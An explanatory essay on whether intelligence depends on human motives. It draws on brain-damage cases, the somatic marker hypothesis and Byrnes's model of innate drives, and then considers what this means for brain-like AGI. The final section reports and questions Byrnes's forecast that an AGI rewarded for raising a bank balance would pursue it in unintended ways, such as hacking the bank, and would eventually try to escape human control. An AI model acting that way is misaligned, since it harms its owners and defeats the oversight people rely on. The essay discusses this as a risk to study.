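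Brain damage can also remove a particular motive. A rare genetic disease destroyed both amygdalae, small brain structures that are important for fear, in a woman known as S.M. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011) took her to a haunted house and to a shop that sold snakes and spiders, and she showed almost no fear. Although she had always said she hated snakes, she held one out of curiosity. Her intelligence is in the normal range. She has not lost all fear, however. In a later experiment, she panicked when she breathed air high in carbon dioxide.

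In other patients, damage in this area affects cognition as well as motivation. *Klüver-Bucy Syndrome After Bilateral Selective Damage of Amygdala and Its Cortical Connections* describes someone who became hypersexual and kept putting things in their mouth. The patient also had memory problems and trouble recognising things by sight. Someone who can't tell what an object is might put it in their mouth to find out, so behaviour that looks like a new desire may partly result from a cognitive problem.

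### EVR and the somatic marker hypothesis

The best-known evidence that intellect does depend on motivation comes from a patient called EVR. In *Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation* (1985), Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio describe a successful accountant who had surgery for a brain tumour at 35. He lost much of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, on both sides. Afterwards his IQ was still well above average, and he passed the Wisconsin card-sorting test that Habib's professor failed. But he went into business with a man of doubtful reputation and went bankrupt, lost several jobs and was twice divorced. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours, because he compared menus, seating and atmosphere, and drove to each one to see how busy it was.

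EVR could still reason about practical problems in the abstract. When Saver and Damasio (1991) gave him imaginary social situations, he could list many possible actions and predict the consequences of each. His trouble was in choosing. Damasio noticed that EVR also seemed to feel very little, even about his own misfortunes, and inferred that good decisions depend on emotion.

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the brain links it with the unpleasant bodily state that followed, such as a tight stomach. When a similar choice comes up, the brain partly recreates that state, which puts the person off before they have worked through all the consequences. Someone without these signals has to compare every option by reasoning alone, which takes too long.

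Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) tested people with this kind of damage on what is now called the Iowa Gambling Task. Players pick cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry penalties that leave players $250 behind on average after ten cards. The other two pay only $50 a card but leave players $250 ahead. Healthy people gradually move to the decks with smaller payments, while patients like EVR keep choosing the ones that lose money. In later experiments, healthy players, but not the patients, began to sweat slightly before picking from a losing deck, apparently before they could explain what was wrong with it.

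Critics have found problems with most steps of this argument:

- Maia and McClelland (2004) questioned healthy players more carefully and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they started to choose well. They may not have needed bodily hunches.
- Fellows and Farah (2005) pointed out that the bad decks pay well at the start, so players have to abandon a preference they have just learned. When they rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage played normally.
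- Heims and colleagues (2004) tested people whose autonomic nerves had failed, which greatly reduces changes in heart rate and sweating. They did not do worse than healthy people on the gambling task.

Damasio can answer the last objection because his hypothesis allows the brain to simulate a bodily state without producing it. But this makes the hypothesis harder to test, since normal bodily responses support it and their absence doesn't count against it.

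A simpler possibility is that EVR no longer had stable preferences. Fellows and Farah (2007) found that people with ventromedial damage were unusually inconsistent even when they only had to say which of two foods or colours they liked better. If someone's preference between two restaurants keeps changing, more reasoning won't help them choose.

EVR kept his high IQ but lost some intelligence in Bostrom's sense. Whether he lacked bodily signals or stable preferences, the case suggests that planning needs a working system for telling better options from worse. It doesn't suggest that the system has to favour decent or even typically human ends; for example, a burglar who feels uneasy about a house with a dog is using the same kind of signal as a banker who feels uneasy about a loan.

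EVR, KD and Habib's professor all fell ill as adults, so their cases leave open whether they could have developed their abilities without the usual human motives.

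## Does a capable brain need human motives in order to develop?

A growing brain probably needs some motives, likely including curiosity. There is no good evidence that it needs kindness, guilt or most other human motives. But researchers have not found a person who never had any social motives, so nobody knows what such a person's mind would be like.

### How drives become goals

To explain how the brain gets its goals, Steven Byrnes divides it into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem (*Two subsystems*, revised 2026).

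The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Byrnes thinks it starts out knowing nothing. Its first signals are random and might only make a baby twitch, but they become useful as it learns. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a companion post, compares it to an empty flash drive, which holds no data but already contains a good deal of engineering. Genes similarly provide the brain's rules for learning and large-scale wiring, so this is not quite the old idea of a blank slate.

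The Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. It controls some reactions directly. In mice, for example, one brainstem circuit detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird, and connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run away. The Steering Subsystem also sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem, for instance when a hungry animal finds food. The built-in sources of these rewards are called innate drives.

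In AI, the same learning algorithm can get very good at chess or at Go, depending on the rewards and data it receives. Similarly, Byrnes thinks human and squirrel brains learn in roughly the same way, but a person's brainstem might reward high social status while a squirrel's rewards burying nuts. He admits this is oversimplified.

An adult's explicit goals come from both subsystems. When someone wants to get out of debt, for example, only the Learning Subsystem can represent debt, but it has no built-in preference for being solvent. An essay in the magazine Asterisk uses laughter to explain how Byrnes thinks the brain connects the two subsystems. Babies laugh when they notice slight signs of danger but are basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. Circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors learn to predict this reaction from activity in the Learning Subsystem. As the child's concepts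 become more abstract, so do the situations that trigger laughter, which can eventually include hearing a joke about accountants. Shame in front of a respected colleague might develop the same way, even though genes don't specify what a colleague is.

On this account, intellect makes many adult goals possible but doesn't determine which ones a person has, because the same learning system could have developed with different drives.

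### Which drives does intelligence need?

Byrnes sorts possible innate drives into three categories:

- Drives that a mind needs in order to become generally intelligent. His tentative examples are curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to people, language and technology.
- Other drives that humans have. These include hunger, disgust, fear of spiders and the social drives behind love, guilt, loyalty and a sense of justice.
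- Drives that no human or animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance or to invent a better solar cell.

The case for curiosity comes partly from AI. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to do many things correctly before scoring any points, so a program that learns only from points gets almost no feedback. Programs did much better once researchers also rewarded them for exploring.

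Byrnes thinks a mind might need an innate curiosity drive only at the beginning. A knowledgeable AGI trying to invent a better solar cell will look for new information and investigate surprises because it has learned that doing so helps with inventions, even if it doesn't value discovery for its own sake. A mind that knows nothing hasn't yet learned that information is useful, so it needs some other reason to explore.

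A mind could do without curiosity only if it still wanted something else. The businessman who developed auto-activation deficit after a wasp sting asked no questions when left alone, presumably because he had no active goal that the answers would have helped him reach.

Curiosity may also need some direction. Byrnes points out that a purely curious mind could spend for ever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Human babies seem partly protected from this because their brainstems direct their attention towards faces and speech. He expects an AGI would need something similar, at least early in training.

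### Growing up without the usual social drives

Byrnes is much more confident that intelligence doesn't require social drives. His main example is high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known well. They understood language, maths and science, and could carry out elaborate plans. If an AI could do everything they can do, he argues, we would call it AGI without hesitation. He also mentions autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and S.M., the woman whose disease destroyed both her amygdalae. Their social drives differ, but he counts them all as generally intelligent, by which he means that they have broad human competence, not a particular test score.

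Autism begins in early childhood, so it is better evidence about development than a stroke at 60. But many autistic people want friends, and unusual social behaviour doesn't have to come from a missing drive. Schizophrenia is also limited evidence, because it usually begins after childhood, when people have done much of their learning, and it often impairs memory and attention.

S.M. is a particularly awkward example because Byrnes places the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem. Her disease may have destroyed some of the learned connections that normally trigger fear but spared the innate machinery for it, in which case she still had the drive. That would explain why snakes didn't frighten her but air high in carbon dioxide made her panic.

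Byrnes concedes that sociopaths have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. His examples therefore show that a mind can do without some of the usual social drives, but not that it can do without all of them. Each drive may be dispensable only if others remain.

All these people also grew up among others whose social drives were more typical. Parents talked to them, teachers explained fractions, and earlier generations had developed the language and mathematics they learned. A sociopath can benefit from this without wanting to contribute to it. We don't know whether a society of only sociopaths could raise capable children, or whether it would have developed much mathematics to teach them.

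That gap matters more for theories of human evolution than for AI, because developers can give a machine human knowledge ready-made. The machine might still need a drive to pay attention to people and what they say, which is arguably a social drive. This somewhat blurs Byrnes's boundary between necessary drives and other human drives. But paying attention to people is very different from wishing them well, just as a hunter can watch deer closely without caring about their welfare.

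Byrnes also argues that nobody would want to behave ethically for its own sake without some innate drive behind it. If someone tells you that you ought to put pebbles in your ears, you will ask why, and no answer will move you unless it eventually connects with something you already care about. Sociopaths can correctly say what is honourable, but knowing it doesn't motivate them. The pebble argument is close to Hume's view of motivation, so it won't persuade people who reject that view. Sociopaths are harder for those people to explain, though they could say that sociopaths have only learned which answers other people expect, without fully understanding why the answers are right.

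### Does the brain really have two subsystems?

The anatomy matters because evolution might have built some motives or social knowledge into the cortex. If it did, a capable human-like cortex could come with some human motives.

*“Learning from scratch” in the brain* gives several reasons to think that the cortex starts out knowing nothing. One is that the cortex looks broadly similar throughout, although its areas handle tasks as different as vision, language and planning. This makes sense if they all learn in a similar way from different inputs. Another reason comes from Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control a newborn's eye, face, head and limb movements, and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond.

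Experiments on babies are hard to interpret. By three months an infant has been awake for about 4 million seconds, so an ability that looks innate might have been learned. Researchers have also argued for decades about whether newborns copy adults who stick out their tongues. Babies may stick out their tongues at anything interesting, since they also do it in response to flashing lights and bursts of music.

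Byrnes's most unusual argument is about how the brain is wired. The adult cerebellum has some 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that combine incoming signals. Byrnes doubts that the human genome, which contains less than a gigabyte of information, could specify every connection. He suspects that much of the local wiring is random, and comparable cells in genetically identical fruit flies do have different connections. If he is right, other cells have to learn what the combined signals mean.

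Asterisk adds some evidence about the Steering Subsystem. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We might expect this if those areas contain many specialised instincts while the cortex mostly learns. Catherine Dulac's laboratory has found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive mice to seek company. This supports the idea that social drives have innate machinery outside the cortex, though it doesn't rule out such machinery in the cortex too.

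Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think that evolution equipped the mind with many specialised systems, and Byrnes expects that they would reject his view of the cortex. *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) questions whether the brain divides so neatly, because adaptations have different histories and do different jobs, so they probably vary in many ways and don't come "in just two kinds". Byrnes allows for minor exceptions, and he has moved the pallidum out of the Learning Subsystem because he now thinks that it doesn't learn from scratch.

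Brain damage also shows that drive depends on more than the Steering Subsystem. The professor who lost interest in nearly everything had strokes in the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, which belongs to the Learning Subsystem. This is compatible with Byrnes's theory, since rewards can't motivate someone if the circuits that turn them into action no longer work. But it means we can't assign motivation to the Steering Subsystem and intellect to the Learning Subsystem.

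Adult values may be especially hard to separate from the rest of the mind. *Ah Motiva 2* (tsvibt, 2025), a blog post, argues that a single human value isn't one piece of brain tissue, one concept or one plan. For example, someone who meets an old friend might feel a moment of warmth, but the friendship won't restart unless they also resume their old habits of spending time together. Human minds don't keep values separate from other abilities, though a more cleanly designed mind might. This suggests that removing a value from an adult could also disrupt some of their knowledge and skills, even if the innate drive behind it was never necessary for intelligence.

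### Could an intellect work without values?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that intelligence and values can't be independent. Living things have to keep themselves alive, and evolution has given them ways to recognise what helps or harms them. An animal that dislikes bitter tastes, for example, spits out a poisonous berry before it does harm. These values also control attention. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs.

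Heylighen argues that without such a filter, an intellect would face an impossible search. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. That gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Outside chess, there is no limit to what could happen next. Philosophers and AI researchers use the term "frame problem" for the difficulty of working out what is relevant.

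The argument gives good reason to think that a thinking system needs some way to decide what matters, but not that it needs human values. Chess programs beat the best human players using estimates of which positions are promising, and those estimates have nothing to do with food, friends or survival. Relevance also depends on the goal. Steel prices matter to someone who wants paperclips, but someone trying to stay warm has more reason to notice draughts.

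Heylighen could reply that chess is too simple. In the real world, people have many partly conflicting values, which keep one another in check. A person walking towards something attractive may hear a twig crack, and fear then overrides the attraction. Heylighen thinks an agent with only one overriding goal would lose this flexibility and face the unmanageable search again, because it would have to work out how everything affects that goal.

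But an agent with one final goal can still learn many smaller goals that serve it. In *Value systematization*, a later post, Ngo notes that utilitarians, who care mainly about maximising welfare, mostly pursue a stock of useful aims instead of calculating the effects of each action from scratch. A paperclip maker could similarly learn to be alarmed by cracking twigs if they had often preceded damage to its factory. Even if real-world intelligence requires several final goals, there is no obvious reason why they must be human goals.

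Heylighen seems to accept part of this. He argues that AI has no innate desire for power, because it did not have to compete for survival, and that human-like reasoning doesn't imply such a desire. If so, at least one common human motive is unnecessary for human-like reasoning. Heylighen thinks that language models do pick up other human values, because they learn from text in which knowledge and values come together. But this applies to systems that learn by imitating people, and doesn't show what every intelligent system must value.

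### Can reflection change what someone wants?

Intellect might also affect motives later, when people think about what they already value. In a process Ngo calls value systematization, people come to see their existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A child who loves winning games might grow up to want large achievements in general. Someone with many separate worries about pollution, forests and whales might come to think of themselves as an environmentalist. Utilitarians take this much further and treat most moral concerns as aspects of welfare.

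Ngo thinks that people who systematise their values have to balance simplicity against keeping the values they already have, which Ngo calls conservatism. Utilitarianism is very simple but conflicts with many ordinary moral intuitions, so it appeals mainly to people who care a great deal about simplicity. Most people have little urge to systematise some preferences, such as their taste in food. Values can also become narrower, as when someone who begins by valuing friendship in general ends up caring mostly about a few particular friends.

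If Ngo is right, greater ability could change people's goals by helping them notice connections between their values. New beliefs can also change goals, since it would be strange to keep valuing doing what God wants after losing belief in God. But Ngo's examples don't show that more intelligent people systematise more, or that those who do end up with the same values. The result still depends on the values they start with. A person who enjoys winning and a person who feels sorry for animals might both adopt a grander version of what they already wanted, and neither would have much reason to adopt the other's.

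This also limits what we can infer from innate drives. Two people with the same drives could reach different values because one cares more about simplicity, or because they have different beliefs about the world. Choosing an AGI's drives would therefore not let designers fully determine its eventual goals.

### What this means for brain-like AGI

Jeff Hawkins has spent much of his career studying the neocortex, the sheet that makes up most of the human cortex. He founded a non-profit, the Thousand Brains Project, to turn his theory into AI technology (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 281*). He doesn't think such AI would threaten human survival. *Nothing to worry about in AGI* describes how he argued, in a discussion with the writer Sam Harris, that machines would get only the neocortex, which models the world, and not the "old brain", which drives us to seek food, sex and safety.

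Byrnes agrees that a cortex has no goals by itself and says that Hawkins's work helped shape his own theory. But he objects that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. An AGI that does things will need something to do the job of the Steering Subsystem, so its safety depends on which drives the designers give it. Byrnes also finds an inconsistency in Hawkins's 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*. Hawkins writes that the neocortex's model of the world "has no goals or values", which would leave it unable to hope for anything. But he also identifies "us" with that model and describes us as hoping for a better future that the old brain could ruin.

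Hawkins might be right about a system that only predicts what will happen and leaves every decision to people, since it would have little need for goals of its own. But people who wanted a machine to run a business would have to give it some goals, and leaving out hunger and lust wouldn't make those goals safe.

Byrnes expects that the first brain-like AGIs won't have human social drives. Developers will want the quickest route to a capable machine, and they can build one with a learning algorithm, curiosity and perhaps a drive to attend to people. Compassion would be hard to add, because the brain circuits behind it may be very complicated. Rewarding a machine for increasing a bank balance is much easier. Byrnes thinks this would work well at first, but that a more capable machine would increase the balance in ways its designers never intended, such as hacking into the bank. He expects it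 would eventually try to escape human control.

The claim that intelligence doesn't require compassion is easier to support than this forecast, which also depends on what developers do. They might put more work into social drives before their machines become dangerous, and Byrnes is trying to persuade them to. The forecast also assumes that AGI will have a brain-like design. Byrnes expects this because he doubts that language models can reach general intelligence, but Asterisk points out that many AI researchers think large enough language models could.
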